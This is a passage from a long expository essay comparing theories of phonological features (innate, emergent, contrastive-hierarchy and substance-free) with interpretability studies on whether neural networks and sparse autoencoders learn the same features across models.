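In Evenki, a language of Siberia, *v*, *s* and *g* at the start of a suffix become nasals after a nasal consonant. The suffix -*vi* "one's own" is unchanged in *girki-vi* "one's own friend" but becomes -*mi* in *oron-mi* "one's own reindeer". Similarly, -*si* "your" becomes -*ni* in *ŋanakin-ni* "your dog", where *ŋ* is the final sound of English "sing". Other consonants don't change, such as the *d* in *amkin-du*, the dative of *amkin* "bed".

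A conjunction can include only values that all members of the class share. This rules out voicing, because *v* and *g* are voiced and *s* is not, and [continuant], because *v* and *s* let air through the mouth and *g* blocks it. It also rules out place of articulation, because *v* involves the lips, *s* the front of the tongue and *g* the back. *d* has every value that the three sounds do share, such as being a non-sonorant consonant, so any conjunction that covers *v*, *s* and *g* also covers *d* and wrongly predicts *amkin-nu*.

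The Evenki class is as puzzling for Mielke as for a nativist. The three sounds share no obvious phonetic property that *d* lacks, and Mielke says only that such a class must have a history, possibly a very complicated one. The class shows that children can learn a set of sounds that fits no proposed feature, but it doesn't support his account of where classes usually come from.

Better support comes from irregular classes whose members do sound alike. In Bukusu, a Bantu language, a nasal disappears before a fricative or another nasal, but not before a stop. The prefix for "I" therefore has a nasal in *embona* "I see" and none in *eenuuna* "I suck". Fricatives and sonorant consonants such as nasals act together in fourteen of the languages in the survey. The three feature theories cannot group them, because the feature that separates fricatives from stops puts nasals with the stops. But fricatives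 and nasals are both louder than stops and lack the burst of noise that ends a stop. If learners can generalise over any audible resemblance, this class should recur even though nobody has proposed a feature for it.

Related languages often differ in which sounds undergo a similar change. In many Edoid languages of Nigeria, certain consonants become nasal before a nasal vowel. *L* does so in all nine of the languages that Mielke compares, and glides such as *w* do so in all but one. In some of the languages, one more sound also becomes nasal, such as a *b*, an *h* or a fricative made with the lips or the back of the tongue. In Edo, all the oral stops do too. If speakers had chosen from a fixed set of natural classes, any change in the affected sounds should have produced another natural class. Several of these languages instead have a core of similar sounds plus one or two less similar ones.

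Some recurring classes count against Mielke's theory as well. In eight languages, sonorants and voiceless obstruents behave alike while voiced obstruents do not. In Pero, spoken in Nigeria, a stem-final *p* becomes identical to a following *k* or *n*, but a vowel separates it from a following voiced stop. Mielke found no phonetic property that sonorants and voiceless obstruents share and voiced obstruents lack. Phonetic similarity therefore explains more of the recurring classes than the standard features do, but not all of them.

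### Laterals between stops and fricatives

Laterals are sounds like *l*, in which the tongue blocks the middle of the mouth and air escapes round the sides. They count as [+continuant] if the feature requires only that air flow through the mouth, but not if the air must flow along the middle. Chomsky and Halle noticed the difficulty in 1968, and textbooks still differ. In an informal survey of eleven textbooks, Ellen Kaisse found that six treated *l* as a continuant, three as a non-continuant and two as variable.

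Languages also differ in whether *l* behaves like a continuant. In Finnish, the *n* of the participle ending -*nut* becomes identical to a preceding *s*, *r* or *l*, as in *noussut* "risen" and *tullut* "come". A preceding *t* instead becomes *n*, so *avat-* "open" gives *avannut*. *L* thus behaves like the continuants *s* and *r*. In Basque, *n* and *l* shift to the place of articulation of the next consonant, while *r* stays as it is, so *l* behaves like a non-continuant. In Catalan, *l* behaves both ways in a single pattern. The stops *b*, *d* and *g* soften after continuants such as vowels and *z*, but after *l* only *b* and *g* soften.

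The survey contains 928 classes with at least one lateral. Most provide no evidence about [continuant], either because other features can describe them or because no feature theory can describe them. Of the 66 that require a value for [continuant], 36 group laterals with continuants and 30 with non-continuants. Mielke repeated the count for other sounds, limiting the stops and fricatives to those made with the front of the tongue.

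| Sounds | Classes that require [+continuant] | Classes that require [−continuant] |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced fricatives | 41 | 6 |
| Laterals | 36 | 30 |
| Nasals | 25 | 9 |
| Voiced stops | 1 | 43 |

Stops and fricatives are clear cases under any definition of [continuant] and behave almost uniformly across languages, but sounds whose status depends on the definition vary from language to language. Nasals, which block the mouth but let air through the nose, behave as continuants more often than not, although all three theories either class them with the stops or allow that classification.

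A nativist could split [continuant] into one feature for airflow along the middle of the mouth and another for airflow anywhere in the mouth. Nasals would then need a third feature that includes airflow through the nose. Each addition fits the data better but brings the innate list closer to a list of everything people can hear or do with their mouths. Alternatively, Universal Grammar could contain a single [continuant], and each learner could decide where *l* belongs. This position is coherent, and the survey doesn't refute it. However, the phonetics of *l* would then explain why it varies and *d* does not, and learners' decisions would account for much of what Mielke attributes to the construction of features.

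Kaisse had drawn the opposite conclusion from seventeen languages, arguing that laterals are non-continuants and that the apparent exceptions do not depend on continuancy. Her explanation may be right for some of Mielke's 36 classes, but it is less convincing for all of them, since they make up more than half of the decisive cases.

### No break between natural and unnatural classes

If natural classes came from innate features and the rest from historical accidents, the two kinds should differ visibly in frequency. Mielke ranked the classes in each theory by frequency and found a smooth decline from classes that occur hundreds of times to classes that occur once, with no gap where the natural ones should end. In Unified Feature Theory, the unnatural class of rounded vowels and *a* occurs 31 times, more often than most natural classes. Many possible natural classes never occur in the survey,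 which contains only 271 of the 575 that *The Sound Pattern of English* can define with two features.

The results for *The Sound Pattern of English* are less favourable to Mielke than those for the other two theories. The 113 most common classes are all natural in its feature system, and the most common unnatural class occurs only six times. Mielke replies that the method undercounts unnatural classes. If a theory lacks a feature for some common class, that class has to be described by different unions in different languages, so it is counted as several rare classes. This is a fair point, but the ranking still resembles what Clements would expect, since he wanted features to account only for the common patterns.

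The smooth decline also does not by itself rule out innate features. Most nativist theories specify which classes are possible and attribute their frequency to other causes. Elizabeth Sagey (1986) also predicted that classes definable with fewer features should be more frequent. In all three theories, however, many of the most common classes require two or more features.

Mielke predicts that the features with the clearest phonetic effects should define the most classes. He compared how often each feature defines a class, adjusted for how many sounds in each language it could distinguish, with studies of which distinctions listeners hear best. Nasality and voicing rank high on both measures. Contrary to the prediction, stridency, the harsh noise of sounds like *s*, ranked last in adjusted frequency among the eleven features he compared, though it came first in one listening study and third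 in another.

Learning experiments have produced similar results. Some have found that people learn phonetically natural patterns more easily, which both theories allow, and others that people learn unnatural ones readily too. None of the experiments Mielke reviews found a sharp boundary between patterns that are easy to learn and those that are hard.

### Sign languages and animal hearing

Sign languages have phonology too. Signs differ in handshape, location and movement much as words differ in their sounds, and linguists analyse these differences with features. But features such as [nasal] and [voice] have no use in American Sign Language. Wendy Sandler's 1989 model instead has features for individual fingers and for whether the hand is open, closed or bent. Proposed inventories range from 20 features, seven of them with more than two values, to 299.

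Nativists could answer that each innate feature has two physical forms, one for speech and one for signing. Sign and speech features should then be organised in similar ways, but Mielke finds only very general similarities, such as both having a category for place. The groupings in each follow the anatomy that the language uses. Reiss and Volenec's substance-free features do not avoid this problem. Their innate transduction works identically in everyone, so a [+round] that moves the lips in speakers cannot shape the hand in signers.

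Another answer is that humans have a second innate set of features for signing. Mielke considers this implausible because natural selection would have had little opportunity to produce such a set. Most people are not deaf, deafness is rarely hereditary, and Deaf communities are fairly recent, with the first school for deaf children dating from the 1500s.

The remaining possibility is that signers learn their features. David Corina and Sagey reached this conclusion in 1989, then asked why the features of spoken languages should be any different. A nativist can still argue that only speech has innate features, since evolution had far longer to adapt the brain to it. Sign languages don't disprove this, but they do show that children can acquire a working phonology without innate features made for it. The regularity of spoken phonology therefore doesn't by itself prove that it has innate features.

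Evidence from animals weakens a different argument for innateness, which is based on infants' early ability to tell speech sounds apart. In English, *b* and *p* differ mainly in how soon the vocal folds start vibrating after the lips open. In the 1970s, Patricia Kuhl and James Miller trained chinchillas to distinguish artificial syllables of the two kinds, and the animals placed the boundary very close to where English-speaking adults place it. Richard Aslin and David Pisoni attributed this to a general property of mammalian hearing, that it most easily detects one part of a sound starting before another when the gap is about 20 milliseconds.

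Infants may therefore hear the difference between *b* and *p* for the same reason as chinchillas. Infants' hearing is not evidence for Reiss and Volenec's suggestion that evolution has encoded some of these auditory categories in the genome, since infants would hear the same boundary either way. The chinchilla results don't show that features are learned either, because hearing a boundary between *b* and *p* is much simpler than treating *b*, *d* and *g* as a class.

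### How a learner could build features

An emergent theory also has to explain how children construct features. Nazarov (2014), in *A radically emergentist approach to phonological features*, points out that Mielke does not specify what prompts children to construct them. Nazarov proposes that they are looking for the most general rules they can find, such as a single ban on final voiced obstruents in Dutch instead of separate bans on *b*, *d*, *v* and so on.

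Speakers seem to extend sound patterns to sounds their language lacks. Morris Halle observed that English speakers who pronounce the name *Bach* with its German final consonant still add *s*, not *z*, to form *Bach's*. English lacks that consonant, so they cannot have memorised which ending follows it. They must be applying a rule about voiceless sounds. This is good evidence for features, but it doesn't distinguish innate features from learned ones, because a learned category can also include a new sound.

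Nazarov tested the idea with a computer model that starts with no rules and no features. It learns an invented language in which no word begins with a nasal, no labial occurs between high vowels, and no word ends in *m*. The first two patterns each involve several sounds, so building features for them is useful, but the third involves only *m*. If rules could refer only to features, the third would have to be a ban on final [labial, nasal], but the model can do at least as well by banning *m* as an unanalysed unit. If human learners work like this, a single grammar will refer to the same sound sometimes by its features and sometimes as a whole.

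Diana Archangeli and Douglas Pulleyblank extend the emergent approach from features to the whole grammar, which they think learners build with general abilities such as noticing similarity and frequency. Nazarov describes a 2012 model by Archangeli and colleagues in which rules refer directly to sets of sounds. One vowel harmony rule, for example, is that *e* cannot be a word's second vowel if the first belongs to the set {*i*, *u*}. The model places no limits on which sounds can form a set, so it could easily learn the Evenki class, but it would not by itself explain why sets like that are rare. An emergent theory has to rely on the history of sound changes to explain that.

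The emergent theory can still make predictions that an innate theory does not. Mielke reports a study by Pulleyblank (2003) of Nuu-chah-nulth and Oowekyala, two languages of British Columbia. In both, a feature that distinguishes no sounds in the inventory nevertheless affects how sounds behave. Pulleyblank found that these hidden features always corresponded to something a learner could hear in the language. Universal Grammar, by contrast, would supply features whether or not a language used them. Pulleyblank added that a hidden feature with no audible trace would be compelling evidence for innate features.

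Nazarov's model starts with *m*, *n* and *b* as discrete units and groups them only by how they behave, although Nazarov would like a fuller version to use phonetic information as well. The model therefore does not explain where a learner's discrete units come from, which is the question Reiss and Volenec raise. Other researchers have built models that learn such units from recordings, and Nazarov assumes that this step has already succeeded.

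## The case for learned features organised by a universal principle

If learners can build a feature from any resemblance between sounds, it is unclear how many features they should build for three vowels, or why different languages end up with such similar systems. Elan Dresher, a phonologist at the University of Toronto, argues that innate features allow too little variation among languages and that emergent features may allow too much. He proposes that learners create the features, but the way they organise them is innate.

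Dresher (2014), in *The arch not the stones*, compares features to the stones of a bridge and the contrastive hierarchy to its arch. The image comes from a novel by Italo Calvino, in which a bridge is supported by the line of its arch and not by any one stone. Learners make features from whatever is available in their language, whether properties of speech sounds or the handshapes and facial expressions of signing. The contrastive hierarchy is an ordered series of feature divisions that splits a language's sounds until each is distinguished.

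### The Successive Division Algorithm

Two phonemes usually differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference is contrastive. *The logic of contrast* (Dresher, 2009) gives the example of English /t/, which phonologists may call non-nasal because English also has /n/, even though /t/ and /n/ differ in voicing too.

One common method compares every pair of sounds and keeps a feature only where it is the sole difference between them. This fails for the most common three-vowel system, /i a u/ (roughly the vowels of "see", "father" and "too"). With the features [high], [round] and [back], each pair of vowels differs in two features. The method therefore keeps no features, which leaves the three vowels with identical descriptions.

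Dresher instead reconstructs a procedure from the work of Jakobson and his collaborators, and calls it the Successive Division Algorithm:

1. Treat all the sounds as one undivided set.
2. Choose a feature and divide the set by it. If every member has the same value, the feature is not contrastive in that set, so choose another.
3. Repeat step 2 in every subset that has more than one member, until each sound is alone.

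A sound receives a value for a feature only if that feature divided a set containing the sound. In French /p b m/, for example, if [nasal] comes first, it separates /m/ from /p/ and /b/, which [voice] then divides, so /m/ receives only [+nasal]. If [voice] comes first, it separates /p/ from /b/ and /m/, which [nasal] then divides. Speakers voice /m/ in either case, but it has a value for [voice] only in the second.

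In Dresher's theory, the order of the features varies between languages, and learners infer it from how sounds behave. Dresher links the two by adopting the Contrastivist Hypothesis, which Daniel Currie Hall formulated in 2007. It holds that a language's phonology operates only on the features necessary to distinguish its phonemes, so phonological rules cannot refer to other properties, even if they are audible.

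### Four analyses of /i a u/

Each division adds one set, so three vowels always take two divisions. If [back] comes first, it groups /a/ with /u/ and puts /i/ in its own set, and [low] then separates /a/ from /u/. If [low] comes first, it puts /a/ in its own set, and [back] then separates /u/ from /i/. In the second order, /a/ has no value for [back], although it is pronounced the same way. Dresher works out these two orders and two more with [high] and [round].

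| Order | /i/ | /a/ | /u/ | Possible triggers | Expected merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [back], [low] | non-back | back, low | back, non-low | backing: /a/, /u/; lowering: /a/ | /a/ with /u/ |
| [low], [back] | non-low, non-back | low | non-low, back | backing: /u/; lowering: /a/ | /i/ with /u/ |
| [high], [round] | high, non-round | non-high | high, round | raising: /i/, /u/ | /i/ with /u/ |
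| [round], [high] | non-round, high | non-round, non-high | round | raising: /i/ | /i/ with /a/ |

A vowel triggers backing when it makes another sound back, and likewise for lowering and raising. A language need not have any of these rules, but if it does, only the listed vowels should trigger them. In the last two systems no vowel should trigger backing, even though /u/ is a back vowel there too.

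The mergers follow from Seongyeon Ko and Will Oxford's further hypothesis that two phonemes merge only if they were the last two left in a set. Dresher reports in *Contrastive Hierarchies and Phonological Primes* that Oxford found mergers of just these kinds in the history of the Algonquian languages of North America.

Contrastive features do not fully determine pronunciation, so a vowel specified only as back and non-low could be pronounced in several ways. Speakers tend to make it high and rounded, which sets it further apart from the other vowels and gives [u]. Dresher places these additions after the phonology, where phonological rules cannot use them. Three-vowel languages can therefore sound alike even if their vowels have different contrastive features.

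The algorithm also limits the number of features. Distinguishing *n* phonemes takes *n* − 1 divisions, so a language can have at most *n* − 1 features. With *k* features, a language can distinguish up to 2ᵏ phonemes if it uses the same features in every subset, so it needs at least log₂ *n* features. The eight Turkish vowels need between three and seven features, and the standard analysis uses three. For 32 phonemes, the range is 5 to 31, which is too wide to limit the number much. Dresher also appeals to a tendency for languages to reuse their features, but the algorithm does not explain it.

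### The six vowels of Classical Manchu

Dresher's most detailed example is Xi Zhang's analysis of Classical Manchu. The language had six vowels: /i/, /u/, /ʊ/ (as in "put"), /ə/ (as in the first syllable of "about"), /ɔ/ (as in "thought") and /a/.

Its suffixes show vowel harmony based on the position of the tongue root. One suffix has *ə* in *xəxə-ŋgə* "female", from *xəxə* "woman", but *a* in *aɢa-ŋɢa* "of rain", from *aɢa* "rain". Another has *u* in *xərə-ku* "ladle" but *ʊ* in *paqtʼa-qʊ* "internal organs". The vowels /ə/ and /u/ must therefore share a feature that /a/ and /ʊ/ lack. The obvious candidate is [ATR] (advanced tongue root).

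But /i/ also has an advanced tongue root, and it does not behave like /ə/ and /u/. It occurs in words with ATR vowels, such as *pəki-lə* "make firm", and in words with non-ATR vowels, such as *paqtʂʼi-la-* "oppose". When /i/ is the only vowel in a stem, the suffix has a non-ATR vowel, as in *ili-χa* "stood".

Rounding harmony has a similar gap. After two successive /ɔ/ vowels, a suffix *a* becomes *ɔ*, so *pɔtʂʼɔ* "colour" gives *pɔtʂʼɔ-ŋɢɔ* "coloured". The vowels /u/ and /ʊ/ are also rounded but do not trigger this change, so *χʊtun* "fast" gives *χʊtu-qan* "somewhat fast".

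Two more features complete the analysis. Only /i/ palatalises a preceding consonant (moves its articulation towards the hard palate), so Zhang gives /i/ a feature of its own, [coronal]. In the harmony patterns, /ə/, /a/ and /ɔ/ alternate with one another, as do /u/ and /ʊ/, but no vowel alternates across the two groups. Zhang separates the groups by height, using [low]. The order [low], [coronal], [labial], [ATR] then produces the right features:

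1. [low] separates /ə a ɔ/ from /i u ʊ/.
2. [coronal] separates /i/ from /u ʊ/. It does not divide the low vowels, since none of them is coronal.
3. [labial], the feature for rounding, separates /ɔ/ from /ə a/. It does not divide /u ʊ/, since both are rounded.
4. [ATR] separates /u/ from /ʊ/ and /ə/ from /a/.

By the fourth step /i/ is already alone, so it never receives a value for [ATR] and cannot trigger the harmony. For the same reason, /u/ and /ʊ/ have no value for [labial]. If [ATR] had come before [coronal], it would have grouped /i/ with /u/, and *ili-* should have taken an ATR suffix. If [labial] had come before [coronal], it would have separated /u/ and /ʊ/ from /i/, and both should have triggered rounding.

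Zhang chose the order to fit these patterns, so the fit is not a successful prediction. It is still not trivial, because only five of the 24 possible orders leave /i/ without [ATR] and /u/ and /ʊ/ without [labial].

A child could not learn the divisions strictly in this order. Phonetically, /ə/ could belong with either height group, and Dresher thinks children place it with the low vowels partly because it alternates with /a/. That alternation involves [ATR], the last feature in the order.

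Dresher, like Odden, answers the card analogy by distinguishing what children can hear from what their phonology represents. He cites a 1997 experiment by Christine Stager and Janet Werker, in which 14-month-olds could tell syllables like *bin* and *din* apart, but not when they were names for objects. The result is consistent with this distinction, although the infants may simply have found the naming task too demanding.

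### Odden's features without phonetic content

Dresher's features are abstract but still have phonetic correlates, which Odden removes altogether. In Odden's theory, children give sounds a common feature when a rule treats them alike, and they choose the simplest system that accounts for all the rules. The names of the features are arbitrary.

Odden demonstrates the procedure on Kerewe, a Bantu language of Tanzania. After a nasal, *β* (a *b* made without fully closing the lips), *l* and *h* become *b*, *d* and *p*. For example, the *l* in *a-límá* "she cultivates" becomes *d* in *n-dímá* "I cultivate". Odden infers that *β*, *l* and *h* share a feature, which the rule deletes, and labels it [Approximant].

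The consonants *t* and *tʃ* (the "ch" of "church") become *s*, and *d* and *l* become *z*, before certain suffixes that begin with *i*. For example, *ku-hat-a* "to dislike" has the past form *a-has-ílé*, and *ku-ful-a* "to wash" has *a-fuz-ílé*. Odden analyses this as the deletion of another feature, [Stop]. But when *l* becomes *z* it must also lose [Approximant], since *l* changes after a nasal and *z* does not. He concludes that [Approximant] is attached to [Stop] and is deleted with it.

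So *h* and *β* also have the feature [Stop], although neither sound stops the flow of air. This would be a contradiction in a theory that defines features phonetically, but for Odden "Stop" is only a label for how the sounds behave.

The complete analysis needs seven features, which apply to both consonants and vowels. [Approximant], for instance, may also distinguish *e*, *o* and *a* from *i* and *u*. A few values remain undetermined, and Odden suggests that learners assign them at random. In Vietnamese and Hawaiian, where he finds few or no rules that change one sound into another, learners would assign most features this way.

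Odden's analysis of Kerewe shows that rules can determine most of a feature system without any phonetic information. But he did the analysis by hand, starting from sounds and sound patterns that a child would first have to identify. In his theory, only the form of features and rules is universal. If [Stop] includes *h* in Kerewe, finding a feature called [Stop] in another language means very little. The recurrence of particular classes, such as nasals, needs another explanation, such as Mielke's account based on the history of sound changes.

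Dresher keeps phonetic content because it seems to limit how far features can drift from pronunciation. His evidence comes from Ross Krekoski's work on Chinese tones. Tones in Beijing and Pingyao that descend from the same older tone hold the same position in both dialects' hierarchies, although they now sound quite different. In Tianjin, two tones have swapped positions, apparently because the old grouping no longer matched their pitch. The match between Beijing and Pingyao is weak evidence, because Krekoski arranges the tones by which ones differ in a single feature, and two features allow only three such arrangements of four tones.

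### Whether contrast belongs to grammar

Reiss and Volenec reject any role for contrast in grammar. Phonologists look for pairs of words that differ in one sound, and learners may do something similar, but Reiss and Volenec consider this a way to discover a grammar, not part of the grammar. They regard the appeal to contrast as a remnant of functionalism, which explains language by its use in communication. They argue that a grammar is a computational system that is not designed to make speakers understood. It often makes different words sound the same, for example through final devoicing.

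Much of Dresher's theory survives this objection. The Manchu harmony rule refers to [ATR], not to contrast. Contrast matters only when the learner decides which vowels have a value for [ATR]. Reiss and Volenec also allow learners to use contrast, so they disagree with Dresher mainly about whether learners use it to add features or to remove them.

In *Contrast is irrelevant in phonology*, Reiss analyses Russian /v/ without using contrast. Russian obstruents take on the voicing of a following obstruent. /v/ undergoes this change but does not cause it in other sounds. Reiss explains this by leaving /v/ without a value for [voice], much as Zhang leaves Manchu /i/ without one for [ATR]. Both sides therefore use missing values, but Dresher's theory has the advantage of allowing only those that some order of divisions can produce.

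The best reply to Reiss and Volenec would be a sound pattern that the hierarchy itself affects. Dresher suggests vowel reduction in São Paulo Portuguese, which has seven oral vowels in stressed syllables, five before the stress and three in unstressed final syllables. Graziela Bohn had used other sound patterns to order this dialect's features as [back], [low], [high] and a tongue-root feature. Removing the tongue-root division leaves five vowels, and removing the [high] division as well leaves three. Reiss and Volenec could still describe these facts with rules that delete particular features, but those rules would not explain why the contrasts disappear in this order.

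Odden gives contrast no special role either. He holds that if the strongly aspirated *p* of English "pin" is a separate sound in the phonology, it needs its own combination of features, even though it never distinguishes a word from one with a plain *p*.

### Predictions about sound patterns

If only contrastive features are active, some classes that look phonetically odd should be regular. Dresher and Hall, in *Emergent features + contrastive hierarchies*, give the example of Vietnamese, where a syllable may end in a glide (a sound like *w* or *y*), a nasal or a voiceless stop, but not in *l*, a fricative or a voiced stop. The permitted sounds share no obvious phonetic property. They explain the pattern as a ban on [+continuant] and [+voice]. Nasals are voiced and glides let air through, but in Dresher and Hall's hierarchy neither property is contrastive for those sounds. Odden would give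 this example less weight because he bases features on rules, not on which sounds occur where.

Dresher and Hall also reinterpret the lowering of *o* around Schaffhausen, which Mielke argues spread from *r* to consonants such as *t* and *s* because they are phonetically similar. But speakers there tend to pronounce *r* at the back of the mouth, unlike *t* and *s*. Dresher and Hall propose that *r* and these consonants are alike because none of them has a contrastive place feature. Their explanation is better than Mielke's only if *r* was already pronounced this way when the pattern spread.

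The hidden features that Pulleyblank found in Nuu-chah-nulth and Oowekyala count against the Contrastivist Hypothesis, because they are active without being contrastive.

Dresher can sometimes avoid such counterexamples by treating a pattern as phonetic or by changing the hierarchy. He does both for early Germanic, where *u* became a rounded front vowel before an *i* in the next syllable, so that *ubil* "evil" became *ybil*. Because rounding was not contrastive in his hierarchy for that stage, he treats the change as phonetic at first and proposes that speakers later reordered their features to include [round]. The new order excludes [low], so *a*, which had previously lowered other vowels, should have stopped doing so. Dresher knows of no evidence that the lowering continued.

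The theory also predicts that a vowel's behaviour depends on which other vowels the language has. Richard Compton and Dresher (2011) examined this in Inuit dialects, whose ancestor had the vowels /i u a ə/. If the features are ordered [low], [labial], [coronal], the first two isolate /a/ and /u/, and [coronal] separates /i/ from /ə/. In the North Baffin dialect, /i/ and /ə/ now both sound like *i*, but only the original /i/ turned a following *t* into *s*. The word for "foot" is therefore *isiɣak*, while "palm of the hand", which had /ə/, is *itimak*.

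Other dialects have lost the distinction entirely, leaving only three vowels. [Low] and [labial] are enough to distinguish these, so /i/ has no [coronal] feature and should not palatalise consonants. Compton and Dresher found that *i* palatalises only in dialects with evidence of a present or former contrast with the fourth vowel, and no dialect has extended the pattern to every *i*.

Neither rival theory predicts this restriction. An innate [coronal] would be available to /i/ however many vowels a language had, and on Mielke's account a front vowel could always lead to palatalisation. But the restriction also has a plausible historical explanation. When /ə/ merged with /i/, some *i*'s palatalised consonants and others did not, and children may have abandoned a rule when they could no longer predict where it applied. The dialects are also closely related, and the prediction holds only if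 they all kept the old order of features.

A stronger test would work whatever the order of the features. Under Dresher's theory, three vowels allow only two contrastive features, whatever those features are. A language with only the vowels /i a u/ would appear to need three if /i/ palatalised consonants, /u/ rounded other sounds and /a/ lowered other vowels. If all three patterns were phonological, such a language would be strong evidence against Dresher's theory but compatible with both rival theories.

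## The case that neural networks converge on the same features

Interpretability researchers can train the networks they need and check whether the same features appear in each, whereas linguists can only look for a three-vowel language that would test Dresher's theory.

The universality hypothesis is that different neural networks converge on the same features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated it in *Zoom In* as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The hypothesis concerns only whether features recur. Nobody in this debate thinks that the features exist before training, because a network's weights start out random.

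If neural networks converge on the same features, researchers could compile what Olah and colleagues call a periodic table of visual features and consult it for each new network. The group compares the alternative to a world in which every animal species has an unrelated anatomy. Anatomists there might study only humans and a few domestic animals, and interpretability researchers would likewise have to concentrate on a few important networks.

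Olah and colleagues based the hypothesis on two kinds of neuron in image-recognition networks. Curve detectors respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, which helps to find an object's edge against a blurred background. Both appeared in four architectures, and low-level features like these also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and did not know whether low-level features were typical. Both detectors are useful for almost any photograph, so they are likely to arise independently.

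### Matching features by their activations

Comparing features is harder than it sounds because two networks share no coordinates. The tenth neuron of one network has no connection with the tenth neuron of another, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) can represent *b* in one and nothing in particular in the other. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs, record how strongly each feature responds to each input, and correlate the two lists of strengths:

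r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the strengths of the two features on input i, and ā and b̄ are their averages. The correlation r is 1 if one strength is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Each feature's match is the feature in the other network with which it has the highest r.

Suppose two speech networks, A and B, process the sounds *p*, *b*, *t* and *d*, and a researcher wants to find the feature in B that matches A's voicing feature.

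| Feature | *p* | *b* | *t* | *d* | Correlation with A's voicing feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, voicing | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| B, voicing | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.96 |
| B, lips | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, *b* only | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

For B's voicing feature, the numerator is 15 and the denominator is √(9 × 27) ≈ 15.6, which gives 0.96. The match is good even though B's feature is stronger overall and favours *b*.

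A poor match doesn't prove that two networks differ. The small and large dictionaries in the earlier SAE example describe the same network. Yet on these four sounds, the small dictionary's voicing entry has a correlation of only 0.58 with both the large dictionary's entry for *b* and its voicing entry, which is active only for *d*.

A good match does not prove that two features are the same. Olah and colleagues point out that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. Searching a large dictionary for the best match also produces some high correlations by luck, so researchers need to compare their results with the level expected by chance.

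### From neurons to dictionary features

Few individual neurons match, even between networks trained in nearly the same way. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared language models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, which they considered the most favourable conditions for universality. They correlated every pair of neurons across the models over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 1 to 5 per cent of the neurons passed their threshold for universality.

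Dictionary features match across networks more closely than neurons do. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) from different random seeds, then trained an SAE on each. The typical feature in the first dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

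Bricken and colleagues also found that features with similar activations usually had similar effects on the networks' predictions, when they counted only the effect on the token that actually came next. Across all possible next tokens, the effects could differ. Two features that respond to Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91 in their activations but only 0.23 in how they changed the probabilities of possible next tokens. For another pair, which responds to the abbreviated name of a scientific journal, the correlations were 0.98 and below zero. Yet both features of that pair strongly promoted the correct next token, a full stop, and differed only on tokens that were implausible anyway.

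Both networks had one layer, the same architecture and the same training data. Bricken and colleagues called this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for, and looked for signs of a stronger version in earlier research. They found reports of similar features, including one for French and one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They found no clear counterpart to the emotion neurons reported in a network trained on images and text. Such comparisons can mislead, because anyone who looks through thousands of features will find some that resemble published ones.

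### Transformers and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with different architectures. Pythia, with 160 million parameters, is a transformer, which uses attention to look back at earlier tokens. Mamba, with 130 million, has no attention and instead keeps a running summary of the text. Both models learned from the same collection of text, divided into tokens in the same way.

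Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 entries on each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They ran a million tokens through both networks and searched Mamba's features, about 590,000 in all, for the best match to each Pythia feature. They then repeated the search with models more closely related to the original Pythia.

| Where Wang and colleagues looked for matches | Average best correlation |
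|---|---|
| The same Pythia, with SAEs retrained from another seed | 0.806 |
| A Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs of the same size and sparsity | below 0.2 |

The network's architecture seems to matter less than the tool that extracts the features. Changing the architecture lowers the average correlation by only 0.044 more than changing the network's seed does, and for over 60 per cent of Pythia's features, the correlations under these two changes differ by less than 0.05. Retraining the SAEs on the same network causes the largest drop, from a perfect 1 to 0.806. This problem can be worse in larger dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports one case in which SAEs trained from two seeds shared only 30 per cent of their entries.

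Matched features also tend to lie at similar relative depths, so a feature from Pythia's fifth layer most often has its match around Mamba's tenth. The result holds for networks with 2.8 billion parameters, where the average match with Mamba rises to 0.792. It is weaker for a third architecture, RWKV. Pythia's features have an average best correlation of 0.61 with RWKV's, but RWKV's features average 0.49 with Pythia's, so many of them have no close counterpart in Pythia. The match also depends on the analyst's settings. Quadrupling the sparsity penalty raised the match between Pythia and Mamba from 0.673 to 0.720.

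The best matches are mostly simple features. More than a quarter of Pythia's features have a correlation above 0.95 with some Mamba feature, and those with correlations close to 1 typically respond to a single token. It is not very surprising that single-token features recur, since both networks receive the same tokens as input. A pair of features for the phrase "more or less" has a correlation of 0.83, while a pair for the titles of books and similar works has a correlation of only about 0.36. Features with correlations below 0.2 are mostly uninterpretable.

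Wang and colleagues suggest that complex features in different architectures often share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples. They therefore could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture. Their caution is sensible, but it makes the universality hypothesis harder to refute. If a correlation of 0.95 shows that two features agree, and features with a correlation of 0.36 may also agree, correlations alone can't show that two networks have different complex features.

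The universality hypothesis also covers circuits. Wang and colleagues examined the circuits for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, Transformers and Mamba both predict "B". Transformers do this with one component that records which token came before each token and another that looks up the record. Mamba uses the same method but stores the information about "B" one token later than it could, and Wang and colleagues don't know why.

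### One dictionary for three vision models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) avoids matching by training a single dictionary for several networks. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use the same list of entries. At each training step, one randomly chosen network's encoder computes the strengths of the entries for a batch of images. Every decoder must then reconstruct its own network's activations from those strengths. An entry therefore has a different direction in each network but should respond to the same thing in all of them.

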